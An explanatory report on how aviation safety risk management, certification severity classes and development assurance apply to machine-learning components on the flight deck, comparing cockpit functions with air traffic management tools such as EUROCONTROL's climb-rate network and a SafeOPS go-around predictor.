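# Safety risk management for AI on the flight deck

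## How does aviation manage safety risk, and what does machine learning change?

Safety risk management (SRM) is how aviation organisations describe a system, find its hazards, judge how severe and how likely their effects are, and reduce the risk until an authorised manager accepts it. The flight deck is the cockpit and its crew, displays, controls and the aircraft systems they use in flight. Engineers have so far designed each part and written each line of code in that equipment, and the methods for showing that it is safe depend on this. Manufacturers now want to add functions that contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has collected use cases that include a camera system that guides a landing, a tool that suggests a radio frequency to the pilot, and a system that taxis the aircraft.

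Two processes apply to any such function. The manufacturer must show the certifying authority, through a safety assessment, that the aircraft's systems are safe by design. The airline and the authorities that oversee the airspace then manage operational risk through a safety management system. The two processes share a vocabulary, but some terms have different numerical values in each.

### The safety management system

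The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) divides a safety management system into four components: safety policy, safety risk management (SRM), safety assurance and safety promotion. Most of the daily work falls under SRM and safety assurance. An organisation carries out SRM when it plans a change. Safety assurance is the monitoring that follows, and the organisation returns to SRM if it finds a new hazard or an ineffective control. The order binds the FAA's own offices. Airlines and manufacturers conduct their own SRM, and the FAA generally does not do it for them.

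SRM has five steps. Suppose an airline wants its pilots to calculate take-off speeds on a tablet. First, the safety team describes the system: who enters the aircraft's weight, where that number comes from, and what the crew does with the result. Second, it identifies hazards, which are conditions that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident, such as a take-off speed that is too low because someone mistyped the weight. Third, it analyses the risk by listing the possible effects, such as a tail strike or a runway overrun, and estimating how severe and how likely each one is. Fourth, it compares those estimates with the criteria for acceptable risk. Fifth, it designs controls, perhaps a separate calculation by the second pilot, and estimates the residual risk assuming the controls are in place. The team must also check that the controls don't introduce new hazards.

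The fourth step is usually done with a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. In the FAA order, severity runs from 5 (minimal) to 1 (catastrophic, which means at least three deaths, or the loss of a crewed aircraft with at least one death). Likelihood runs from A, at least once in 100,000 flight hours, down to G, less than once in ten billion. Each cell is red, yellow or green. Only the highest level of management may accept a red, or high, risk. A yellow risk is acceptable if the organisation tracks and monitors it, and a green one only has to be recorded. To make the small numbers easier to grasp, the FAA converts them to calendar time at 10 million flight hours a year, so category D, "remote", means one event every one to ten years.

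Under FAA Order 8040.4C, teams can base likelihood estimates on calculation, observation or expert opinion, in that order of preference. They may not use the lowest likelihood category, G, when an estimate rests largely on opinion. The order is dated September 2023 and took effect 18 months later, and the FAA lists this edition as active.

### Severity, probability and assurance level

Certification focuses more narrowly on what happens to the aircraft and the people in it when a system fails or misbehaves. The US guidance for large aeroplanes is the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), better known as AC 25.1309-1B, which replaced a 1988 edition. Its unit of analysis is the failure condition, a state that affects the aircraft or its occupants and to which one or more failures or errors contribute. The definition includes flight phase and weather, so the same malfunction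 can count as two failure conditions of very different severity.

The severity of a failure determines the maximum probability the authority will tolerate and the function's development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E for how rigorously engineers must develop it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches the five levels to the five severity classes.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
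|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³, with no calculation required | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
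| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last probability, one in a billion, by starting from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours from all systems together. If a typical large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may use a hundredth of that allowance. In practice, nobody expects a condition that meets the target to occur at all. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly 60,000 hours each will accumulate 60 million hours, in which a condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ would occur 0.06 times on average.

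A low probability is not enough to satisfy the rule, because a catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure, however improbable. The FAA describes the numerical values as a supplement to engineering judgement. Its two documents also define the same terms differently. "Remote" covers roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour in the circular, but 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ in the SRM order. "Extremely improbable" begins at 10⁻⁹ in the circular and at 10⁻¹⁰ in the order. Severity in the order is based on injuries, deaths and damage. The circular also includes workload, so a display that confuses the pilots can be classed as "hazardous" even if no one is hurt.

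The DAL exists because failure probabilities don't cover mistakes in requirements or software. Engineers can measure how often hardware wears out and breaks, but a mistake of this kind has no such rate, because it is in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions arise. Exhaustive testing can find such mistakes in simple systems, but complex systems have too many possible states to test them all. For these, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, a planned and documented process that gives enough confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors. The process becomes stricter as the possible effect becomes more severe. The mapping in the table applies to large passenger aircraft. The FAA roadmap says level D may be enough for a system that could cause loss of control of a small drone.

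### A worked example: an autopilot on approach

Engineers apply these rules in a chain of three assessments. The method comes from *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (ARP4761A, 2023), published by the standards body SAE International. Its companion, *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (ARP4754B, 2023), covers the development process. The FAA recognises both documents as ways to show compliance.

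The chain starts with the functional hazard assessment (FHA), which lists how each function can fail, in which phase of flight, and with what effect. For example, if a conventional autopilot that can fly the final approach disconnects in cruise and sounds an alert, the pilots take over and the condition is minor. If it commands full nose-down in cruise, the crew has height to recover, but people in the cabin may get hurt, so analysts might classify the condition as hazardous. The same command fifty feet above the runway is catastrophic.

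The preliminary system safety assessment then tests whether a proposed design could meet the targets. In an invented example, a single autopilot computer produces such a command once in 100,000 hours. That is 10,000 times too often for a catastrophic condition, and a single failure would be enough to cause it. The designers therefore add a second computer that monitors the first one's commands and disconnects the autopilot when they exceed a limit, so both computers must fail before the aircraft is in danger.

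But the monitor can fail without any sign of it in normal flight. If each computer fails at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a test checks the monitor every T hours, the monitor will be dead for an average fraction λT/2 of the time, and the dangerous combination will occur about λ × λT/2 times per hour. With a test every 100 hours, that rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is five times the target, and the FAA would normally tolerate only three times. With a test at every start-up and two-hour flights, the rate falls to 10⁻¹⁰ and the design passes.

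The multiplication is valid only if the two computers fail independently. A fault in a shared power supply, or a programming mistake copied into both computers, could stop them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent. The calculation doesn't account for programming mistakes, so the autopilot function also receives DAL A. The last step, the system safety assessment, repeats the analysis on the finished design, using test results and measured failure rates instead of assumptions.

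### What a trained model is

Machine learning replaces part of the design work with a search through data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a group of aerospace, rail and car engineers and researchers, says that data essentially determine how a learned component behaves, whereas instructions determine how a classical one does.

The most common learned component in the cockpit proposals is a neural network, which performs a long series of simple calculations. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a camera image. The network processes it through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds them up, applies a simple rule such as "replace negative sums with zero", and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as the positions of the runway's four corners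 in the image. The weights are the network's parameters, and even a modest network has thousands of them.

Engineers set a network's weights through training rather than by hand. In supervised learning, the kind that current aviation guidance mostly addresses, they collect examples xᵢ, such as images, and label each with the correct answer uᵢ. The network computes a function h_θ(x) that depends on its parameters θ, which include the weights. Training starts from arbitrary parameters and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the average loss (1/n) Σ L(h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ), where L measures how far an answer is from its label. Because almost every input an aircraft meets in service will be new to the network, engineers keep some labelled examples out of training and use them to test generalisation, the ability to give good answers on inputs that were not in the training data.

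A network may generalise poorly to conditions missing from its training data. For example, one trained only on images of dry runways by day may do poorly on a runway under snow. An input unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution input. The network still outputs four corner positions in the usual format, with no sign that they are unreliable unless the designers have added a separate check. For this reason, developers declare an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the component is designed to work. The declaration is useful only to the extent that the training data cover those conditions. If the ODD includes night landings in rain but the training set contains only a dozen of them, the network has little basis for handling such a landing, even though it falls within the declared domain.

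The FAA roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze before certification, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA regards learning AI as a research topic, and nearly all cockpit proposals use learned AI. Like ordinary deterministic software, a frozen network gives the same output each time for the same input. The uncertainty is about which inputs it will receive and what it will output for inputs nobody has tried.

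### Where software assurance loses its footing

The main standard for conventional airborne software is DO-178C, which centers on traceability. Each requirement for the aircraft leads to requirements for the system, then for the software, then to particular lines of code, and each line traces back to the requirement that justifies it. The autopilot monitor might have the requirement "disconnect if the elevator command exceeds the limit for half a second". A reviewer can find the comparison and the timer that implement it, and a tester can try commands just above and just below the limit. Engineers then measure whether the tests derived from requirements have exercised all of the code, because any code left over either lacks a requirement or should not be on the aircraft.

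This procedure can still be carried out on the runway network, but it serves no purpose. The program that runs on the aircraft is a short loop that multiplies and adds. Its lines are easy to trace to a description of the network, and processing a single image runs nearly all of them. But the weights determine how the network handles a snowy runway, and no one can derive the value of a given weight from a requirement. The FAA describes the links between levels as broken at this point, because the learned algorithm replaces the lowest level of requirements.

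The industry had reached the same view some years earlier. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988, was a statement of concerns that examined whether the existing standards for software, hardware and systems fit machine learning. A later presentation by the committee, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), compares machine learning with present practice, in which humans produce designs that other humans can read and audit, and source code can be traced to functional requirements. The detailed design of a learned model is produced by a machine, and people cannot directly understand it or trace it directly to functional requirements.

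A second difficulty is that a network's wrong output may not fit the FAA's definition of a failure or an error. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. An error is a mistake by crew or maintenance staff, or one in requirements, design or implementation. A network could place the runway thirty metres left of its true position even though the processor is working, the code is correct, the labels were accurate and the training ran as planned. No part has broken, and it is hard to identify a mistake in any step.

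Delseny and colleagues explain why such outputs are to be expected by identifying three sources of error in the learning process. First, the family of functions that a network can represent may not include the true relationship. Second, the training data are only a sample of all possible inputs, so the best function for the sample differs from the best function overall. Third, the search for parameters may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. Careful work reduces all three errors, but does not eliminate them for a task as open-ended as reading camera images.

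The joint committee leans towards treating the misplaced runway as a matter of specification, though one could still call it a development error and say that the engineers should have collected more data. The committee regards a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and it takes safety to mean meeting performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. This view is workable, but it means that a component can fully meet its specification and still mislead the crew on a particular approach, because the specification allows some wrong answers.

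The top of the assessment chain still works for machine learning, but the methods lower down do not work as well. An FHA establishes what would happen to the aircraft if a system misplaced the runway, and the answer is the same whether a broken chip or a set of weights caused the error. The FAA accordingly expects its existing regulations, which require that a system perform its intended function without unacceptable hazard, to be adequate for learned AI. Lower down, the autopilot calculation needed a failure rate for each computer, but no parts catalogue gives one for a network that produces a wrong answer when nothing has broken. The usual bottom-up method requires engineers to list each way a part can fail and follow the effects upwards, but the roadmap acknowledges that a model's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable at all. The roadmap judges the existing software and hardware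 guidance inadequate and suggests heavy stress testing of the component, followed by further tests at system and aircraft level.

The European term for the missing piece is learning assurance. EASA defines it as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises sufficiently and is robust. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the data and from tests of the trained model rather than from the code. Confidence in that evidence is still limited. EASA's 2024 guidance initially excludes learned items at DAL A and B, and the 2025 draft of the joint standard went no higher than DAL C. Both therefore leave out functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, unless the design keeps the learned part out of that role.

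### The EASA AI levels

The DAL grades how much harm a function could do. EASA adds a second scale for how much authority the AI has relative to its user. The lowest level comes from the agency's roadmap, as summarised in EASA (2026), and the sublevels come from the 2024 guidance.

| Level | Sublevel | What the AI-based system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | None | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct interaction with the end user and no link to a decision |
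| 1, assistance | 1A, human augmentation | Supports the user in taking in and analysing information |
| | 1B, cognitive assistance | Supports the user in choosing a decision or an action |
| 2, human-AI teaming | 2A, cooperation | Carries out decisions and actions automatically, to help the user reach the user's own goal |
| | 2B, collaboration | Works with the user on a shared goal, and the division of tasks can change along the way |
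| 3, advanced automation | 3A, safeguarded | Decides and acts with full authority, under remote monitoring by a human |
| | 3B, non-supervised | Decides and acts without a human involved |

Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the action. A system that draws a box around the runway on a display would be 1A, and one that recommends going around would be 1B; in both cases the pilot flies the aircraft. At Level 2 the system can select and execute actions itself, while the pilot keeps full oversight, can override it at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3 that authority passes to the system. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on its first guidance for Level 3 and described operations in which the end user is remote or absent.

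EASA uses the AI level and the DAL together to decide how much evidence an applicant must supply, and a low AI level does not imply a low DAL. For example, the pilot still makes every decision when using the box around the runway. But if the box is in the wrong place during an approach in poor visibility and the pilot follows it, the aircraft can end up as far from the centreline as it would with a Level 2 system at the controls.

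## Why is the flight deck a harder place for AI than air traffic management?

Air traffic management (ATM) consists of the ground services and tools that separate aircraft and organise their flow. European organisations have tried AI components there too, mostly to advise people who have some time to question the advice. If a neural network predicts the wrong climb rate for a flight that leaves in two hours, the traffic forecast for a block of airspace will be slightly off. On the flight deck, the crew may have a few seconds to notice that a network has misplaced the runway during an approach in fog.

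The flight deck is a harder place for AI, but this comparison overstates the difference because it sets a low-risk task on the ground against a dangerous one in the cockpit. Some ground tools could endanger many aircraft at once, while some proposed cockpit tools only suggest a radio frequency.

### Approving a design and approving a change

An authority that certifies aircraft equipment approves a design. The manufacturer has to show that the design is safe wherever the approval allows the aircraft to fly, and the approval then covers every copy of the equipment. A ground provider starts from a service that already runs in a known place with known staff. Under EU rules, it treats people, procedures and equipment as one "functional system" and assesses how a change would affect it.

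SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), a review to which the British and Spanish aviation authorities contributed, covers one tool from each setting. The ground tool forecasts how complex the traffic in a controller's airspace will become, and it ran in a shadow environment, separate from live operations. National authorities had no dedicated certification path for such a tool if it only advised, and the provider would validate and approve it under its own safety management system. The cockpit tool warns pilots that their approach is likely to become unstable. Its developers had data only from the Airbus A320 family and a few airlines and airports. The reviewers found significant gaps in its readiness for certification, and they thought it too early to take a formal regulatory position on any of the project's tools.

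The ground tool is treated more lightly because it only advises. SafeTeam expects certification to become a priority once a tool goes beyond advice and becomes a primary part of a safety-critical task.

The two routes have also produced different attitudes to safety, according to an interview study presented at ESREL, a European conference on safety and reliability. For *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI for about an hour each. Four specialised in human factors, three in avionics and three in software. Eight worked in Europe, half worked in the public sector, and the ten averaged 22 years of experience in aviation. The researchers sorted the answers with SOTEC, a framework that the safety researcher Carl Macrae developed from failures of autonomous vehicles. It divides the risks of a technology and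 the people around it into five domains. The interviews yielded eleven risks.

| SOTEC domain | Where the risk arises | Risks the experts raised |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Dependencies between technical and social parts | A faster pace of change than safety checks can follow |
| Organisational | The way people organise and share work | Unclear responsibility for bad decisions; new roles that make skills harder to learn and keep |
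| Technological | The abilities and limits of the technology | Difficulty of certification; confusion because AI seems human |
| Epistemic | The way people gain knowledge or fail to | Few examples of rare events; AI specialists who don't know aviation; loss of hands-on knowledge; accidents that are hard to trace to a cause |
| Cultural | Shared norms and assumptions | Differences between real work and the official description of it; reliance on safety methods that try to foresee everything |

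The interviewees described aircraft manufacture as a tightly controlled certification process that effectively eliminates uncertainty, and safe flight operations as largely a matter of following procedures. Air traffic control involves many people making judgements under time pressure, and one interviewee called it "barely controlled chaos". Hayes and Skogstad conclude that AI may affect these parts of the sector differently. However, their sample was too small to compare disciplines or countries, and the list of eleven risks combines problems from the whole sector.

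The study is therefore evidence of two safety cultures, but it doesn't compare how hard it is to use AI in each. A component that is right nine times out of ten probably fits more easily into a service whose staff expect surprises than into an approval process designed to rule them out. Two ground projects have documented in some detail how such a service can use such a component.

### A network that predicts climb rates

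EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, runs the Network Manager, a central service that processes flight plans and balances traffic against the capacity of airspace and airports. To do this, it calculates each flight's trajectory in four dimensions, including time. The conventional method takes climb and descent rates from BADA, a static database of aircraft performance. But an aircraft's climb also depends on factors such as its take-off mass, which nobody knows accurately a few hours before departure.

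EUROCONTROL trained a neural network on three years of past flights. According to EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the model receives ten numbers representing details such as the airline, the aircraft type and the location of the departure airport. When engineers replayed three days of traffic from 2020 with the new predictions, they measured average improvements of 4.6 to 6.1% across the air traffic network.

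*Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) sets out the safety support case, the argument that EUROCONTROL's services will still behave as specified after the change. The assessment team listed the ways in which the network and the software around it could fail, and traced each failure to its effect on a service. If a fault affects one or a few trajectories, users may receive incorrect flight plans, traffic forecasts or transponder codes, which radar systems use to identify aircraft. A fault that affects many trajectories can stop a service, and the worst effect in the analysis is a total interruption of flight planning, flow management or code assignment.

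Several barriers limit these effects. The network has to return an error code if it can detect that its prediction is wrong. Curtain, a conventional program that builds the trajectory, then checks the prediction against fixed criteria. If the prediction fails, Curtain can calculate the rate from BADA instead. A timer raises an alarm when predictions arrive too slowly, and engineers monitor memory and processor load. The software also has to meet SWAL 4, the least demanding of the four assurance levels for ground software.

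Checks of this kind catch absurd values more easily than plausible mistakes. Suppose the network predicts that an aircraft will climb at 2,000 feet per minute, but it climbs at only 1,500. It will reach 30,000 feet after 20 minutes instead of 15. The prediction looks reasonable, so it probably passes, and the traffic forecast places the aircraft too high during those 20 minutes, by as much as 7,500 feet. Controllers still see its real position on radar. The most important barrier here is that the forecast is far removed from any decision that separates two aircraft.

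The case also rests on assumptions that a cockpit assessor would probably challenge. One is that the network cannot, by design, make consecutive incorrect predictions for different flights, because testing will reveal such faults and developers will correct them. But a network that performs poorly on a new aircraft type could be wrong about every flight of that type. EASA reports that the developers had not yet investigated how the network behaves with an unknown aircraft type or airport.

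Another weakness is that the fallback, BADA, protects the service against a bad prediction but not against a crash that also takes down the program that reads BADA. The network runs inside the same process as the trajectory calculation, because calling a separate server would take too long. If that process fails, the whole flow management system fails. The network also shares memory and processors with Curtain and other critical processes, and Krastev acknowledges that all of these processes are affected if those resources run out.

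Krastev does not rate how severe a failure's effects on the aircraft would be. Under the European rules, a provider in EUROCONTROL's position must show that its service behaves as specified, and the analysis does not count anything the service's users could do to limit a failure. The document is a plan for limiting the risk, and its column for evidence that the barriers work was still empty because the team had left that step until someone decided to put the network into operation.

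### A warning that an aircraft may not land

The second example is a tool that predicts go-arounds, in which the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away, and marks the aircraft concerned on the tower controller's screen. Go-arounds are normal, but they can bring the aircraft close to another that has just taken off. SafeOPS, a project under the SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's partnership for air traffic research, developed the tool.

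Abate and Humm (2022), in *Integrated risk framework*, assessed the risk using EUROCONTROL's existing fault trees for accidents such as runway collisions. A fault tree shows which combinations of smaller failures lead to an accident. Where two independent failures must both happen, their probabilities p and q multiply, as with the two autopilot computers. Where either one is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The researchers marked every point where a prediction could help or mislead a controller, and added branches for misleading predictions. They had too little data to put probabilities on these branches, so they asked controllers for their judgement.

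The most serious effects identified were a conflict on the runway and a runway excursion, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. In the first case, the controller sees the warning, assumes that the runway will stay free and lets another aircraft cross it, but the prediction is wrong and the approaching aircraft lands. In the second, the controller cancels a take-off that has already begun, to avoid having two aircraft close together in the air, and the departing aircraft cannot stop in time.

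The main barrier against both is the controller's training. Controllers may not clear a second aircraft onto a runway once they have cleared one to land, and they learn never to base a clearance on an assumption. They told the researchers that they would cancel a rolling take-off only in an emergency, because cancelling one is harder to handle than two aircraft in the air. The crew on the runway may also notice a wrong clearance and refuse it. As a further safeguard, the designers set a high threshold for warnings, so that about 90% of them would be correct. As a result, the tool predicted only about 20% of go-arounds. The absence of a warning therefore means very little, and Abate and Humm want guidelines that forbid controllers from treating it as a sign that the aircraft will land.

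The evidence that these barriers would hold is thin. Abate and Humm give the number of controllers in their workshops as four in one part of the paper and five in another. Two more controllers filled in a questionnaire, where they rated how likely the tool was to mislead them as 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. People are not always good judges of this.

A simulation gave a better idea of what controllers would do. In *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023) worked with five controllers on one scenario at Munich, in which a departing aircraft had to use a gap of five nautical miles between two arrivals. Without a prediction, the aircraft that went around came within 1.93 nautical miles of the departing one with too little vertical separation, where the standard is at least three nautical miles horizontally or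 300 metres vertically. The table combines the outcomes with the prediction model's accuracy and adds the time an aircraft needs to reach the runway at the simulated speed of 135 knots.

| Distance from runway | Time left | Warnings that are correct | Go-arounds predicted | Result of a correct warning | Result of a false warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 160 seconds | 91% | 8% | Separation kept, departure delayed | Departure delayed |
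| 4 nautical miles | 107 seconds | 87% | 21% | Separation kept | An aircraft that would have landed has to go around |
| 2 nautical miles | 53 seconds | 88% | 34% | No real change | No change |

False warnings reduced capacity but did not make separation worse, because the controllers responded more cautiously. When a warning came at four miles, they kept the departing aircraft waiting on the runway and ordered the arriving one to go around. At Munich's rate of 2.85 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, 100,000 approaches would produce about 60 correct warnings at this distance, nine false ones and 225 go-arounds without a warning. Because a false warning at four miles also leads controllers to order a go-around, a provider that later counted how often go-arounds followed warnings would overestimate the tool's accuracy.

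The simulation used fixed aircraft weights and speeds, and the researchers scripted the predictions in advance. The project's closing report, *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022), states that SafeOPS did not carry out a full system safety assessment or thoroughly investigate the tool's reliability. It also says that some controllers would have been happy with a simpler system that quickly told them when a go-around had begun, without predicting it.

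### Time, authority and independent checks

In both projects, people have time before they must act on the AI's output. A trajectory forecast can be hours old before anyone relies on it, and a go-around warning at four miles leaves the controller almost two minutes. By comparison, an aircraft on a normal three-degree approach at 135 knots descends 3.6 metres every second. From fifty feet, it reaches the ground in about four seconds, or sooner if a faulty command pushes the nose down.

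But the time available varies widely in the cockpit, depending mainly on the function and the phase of flight. The unstable-approach tool collects data from as far out as ten miles, which at the same speed is more than four minutes from the runway, longer than any of the SafeOPS warnings allowed.

Software on the flight deck can also have more direct authority over the aircraft. Neither ground tool is connected to an aircraft's controls, so its output has to pass through a controller, a radio message and a crew before an aircraft moves. An autopilot acts on the controls directly. Designers can withhold that authority in the cockpit too, as with the unstable-approach tool, which only displays text and doesn't recommend any action. The law currently leaves the final decision with a human in both places. US rules give it to the pilot in command, and SafeTeam notes that liability on the ground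 falls on the controller who makes the decision. Even so, designers who want the full benefit of automation will be tempted to let flight-deck software act directly on the controls.

The ground has a clearer advantage in independent checks. In the SafeOPS fault tree, a wrong clearance causes trouble only if the controller issues it and the pilot or driver carries it out without noticing the mistake. These people sit in different places and have different views of the traffic. Two pilots sit side by side and look at the same kind of display, so if a box marks the runway in the wrong place, both see it there. The second pilot is therefore a less independent check than a person outside the aircraft.

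An independent tool helps check an AI only if it covers the same situations. BADA works for the flights the Network Manager already handles. A camera system for landing can be checked against the radio beams of an instrument landing system, but many runways have no such system, and a camera would be most useful there.

### Inputs, computers and updates

The climb-rate network receives ten numbers from an organised database, while a camera network receives perhaps a million pixel values. Those values change with sun, rain, dirt on the lens and every object near the runway. Much of this contrast again comes from the task. The unstable-approach tool, for example, uses measurements such as airspeed and engine performance, which are far tidier than images, although its sensor models are specific to the A320.

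An aircraft takes its AI component to every airport on the airline's network, in every season, whereas a provider can train a tower tool on one airport's traffic and use it only there, as SafeOPS did with Munich. Ground tools can have a milder version of this problem. SafeTeam found that its forecasting tool did not allow for differences in procedure between the London and Scottish flight regions. A provider can solve that by introducing the tool in one region first, but an airline that limits a cockpit tool in the same way has to switch it off on some of its flights.

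Limited onboard computing power is a serious constraint for large image networks that must produce an answer many times a second, on equipment that has restricted power and cooling and also needs approval. It matters much less for small networks. The layer sizes that EASA lists for the climb-rate network imply about half a million weights, which would fit into two megabytes, so a modest onboard computer could hold it. The Network Manager's flow system, by contrast, runs on a cluster of six large servers with 1.5 terabytes of memory, and no airliner carries anything similar for its avionics.

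Almost any function is harder to update on an aircraft than in air traffic management. One expert told Hayes and Skogstad that a manufacturer spends five years researching, testing and qualifying a component, then leaves it alone unless something goes badly wrong. Engineers can collect new data on every flight, but they need further development and recertification before they can add what they learn to the aircraft's software. EUROCONTROL's software library has a function that swaps one trained model for another, which makes it as easy to introduce a mistake as to correct one. Another interviewee pointed out that each round of training can create new hazards. The regulators in the study worried that new versions would arrive before anyone had evaluated the old ones in service.

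The last practical advantage of air traffic management is that new tools are easier to test in parallel with live operations. A provider can feed live traffic to a new tool for months without letting anyone act on its output, or replay past days as EUROCONTROL did. An airline could also record a cockpit tool's output without showing it to the pilots, but it would first have to install the equipment and show that it cannot interfere with anything else. Recorded flight data are a cheaper substitute if they include what the tool needs, but they rarely include the images needed by a neural network that processes camera images.

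A silent trial cannot show everything about a tool in either setting, because people change the situation the tool was predicting once they act on its output. The false warnings at four miles had this effect. A silent trial at Munich would have recorded nine normal landings instead of nine unnecessary go-arounds.

### When the ground tool is the critical one

The best objection to this comparison is that it uses easy ground examples. Conflict alerts, which warn controllers that two aircraft are getting too close, and tools that set the distance between aircraft are also safety-critical. A cockpit fault usually threatens one aircraft at a time, while a ground system serves hundreds.

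EUROCONTROL's work on time-based separation shows how quickly air traffic management loses its advantages over the flight deck. In a strong headwind, aircraft move more slowly over the ground, so a fixed distance between them takes longer to fly and fewer can land per hour. A time-based separation tool instead calculates the distance each pair needs and displays a marker behind the leading aircraft where the next one should be. EUROCONTROL uses machine learning to calibrate these distances. If a marker were half a nautical mile too close, the following aircraft would arrive about 13 seconds early at 135 knots and be more likely to fly into the leading aircraft's turbulent wake. The controller has no quick way to recalculate the distance, and the same error could affect one pair after another.

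The approval of this tool also looks more like that of aircraft equipment. EASA explains that, under European rules from 2023, an approved design or production organisation must take responsibility for integrating EUROCONTROL's software into ground equipment, and that equipment itself needs certification or a formal declaration. The service provider must then obtain approval for the system in which it uses the equipment. The contrast between certifying a design and assessing a change therefore holds much better for the advisory tools than for critical ones.

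The argument about numbers is weaker than the argument about function. Every aircraft in a fleet carries the same trained weights, so a flaw in a cockpit network is present in hundreds of aircraft, even if they meet the triggering conditions on different days. A ground failure affects many flights at once, but a provider that loses a tool can often accept fewer aircraft until it recovers, while a crew fifty feet above the runway has no such option.

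Much of the difference in difficulty between the flight deck and air traffic management (ATM) disappears when one compares tasks of similar severity. A neural network that sets the spacing on final approach is a harder case than one that suggests a radio frequency to a pilot. ATM organisations have so far chosen functions with long warning times, purely advisory output, tidy inputs and a conventional fallback, and a cockpit function can have these features too.

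The remaining differences come from the aircraft. Its AI component must work in conditions that vary between airports, its computers are limited and slow to change, and its crew share the same surroundings. In the last part of an approach, the crew also cannot pause while someone works out what went wrong. These constraints matter a great deal for a tool that guides a landing, but little for one that suggests a frequency.

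## How are a cockpit use case and the components of its risk defined?

"AI in the cockpit" covers too many functions to have a single risk rating, and so do many individual products. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested a digital assistant called AIR-DA with pilots in a simulator. According to DLR (2025), the assistant followed the pilot's radio exchanges with air traffic control during taxi and take-off and helped with instructions and clearances. In cruise it supported the pilot's awareness and decisions, and later it helped to prepare the arrival and landing. A mistake about a taxi clearance can put the aircraft on an occupied runway within seconds, whereas the crew may have half an hour to notice a mistake about an alternative airport in cruise. A single rating for AIR-DA would therefore be wrong for at least one of these functions.

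The pilots faced three flight situations, each with and without the assistant. The aim was to measure effects on situational awareness, workload and decision-making, according to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. Such results show how the whole assistant affects a pilot, but a risk assessment must also cover how often each function is wrong and what happens when it is.

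Engineers split the product into functions. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, start with the overall function and divide it until no function can be divided further. They name each function with a verb and a noun, such as "detect aircraft", which leaves the technical solution open. They mark the functions that contain a learned component, because only those need the extra evidence for machine learning.

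The team must still track how the functions depend on each other. Boeing and EASA have studied an automatic taxi system that, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, recognizes the controller's spoken clearance, reads it back, plans the route and controls the aircraft. If the system gets the name of a taxiway wrong, the read-back gives the controller a chance to correct it. But if it recognizes the name correctly and then plans a route along a different taxiway, the read-back will be correct and give the controller no reason to intervene.

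### What developers propose

Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reports that EASA's early work with the Swiss company Daedalean covered visual landing guidance and visual traffic detection. AIN (2024) describes the landing system as a Level 1A function with a high-resolution camera. EASA's 2024 guidance also includes a virtual use case, Proxima, in which a pilot works with an AI teammate.

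Some projects aim to have AI take over part of a pilot's job. According to SESAR JU, the DARWIN project's aims include replacing the second pair of eyes that checks the pilot in command and detecting when a pilot is incapacitated. DLR's *DARWIN* reports that flight trials of an introductory digital co-pilot confirmed that it can reduce workload. In July 2026, Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026), a maker of flight-planning software, announced a connection between its mobile app and ChatGPT for general aviation. In September 2026, AVweb reported on FOR-DEC AI, Kairos Aeroespacial's decision assistant for crews.

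| Function | Developer or project | What the AI component does | Flight phase | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual landing guidance | Daedalean | Finds the runway in a camera image | Approach, by day | 1A |
| Visual traffic detection | Daedalean | Finds other aircraft in camera images | In the air | 1A |
| Radio frequency suggestion | EASA example | Proposes a frequency to the pilot | Any | 1B |
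| Collision-avoidance advice | DLR's PYCASX | Chooses a climb, descent or turn | Above 10,000 feet | 1B |
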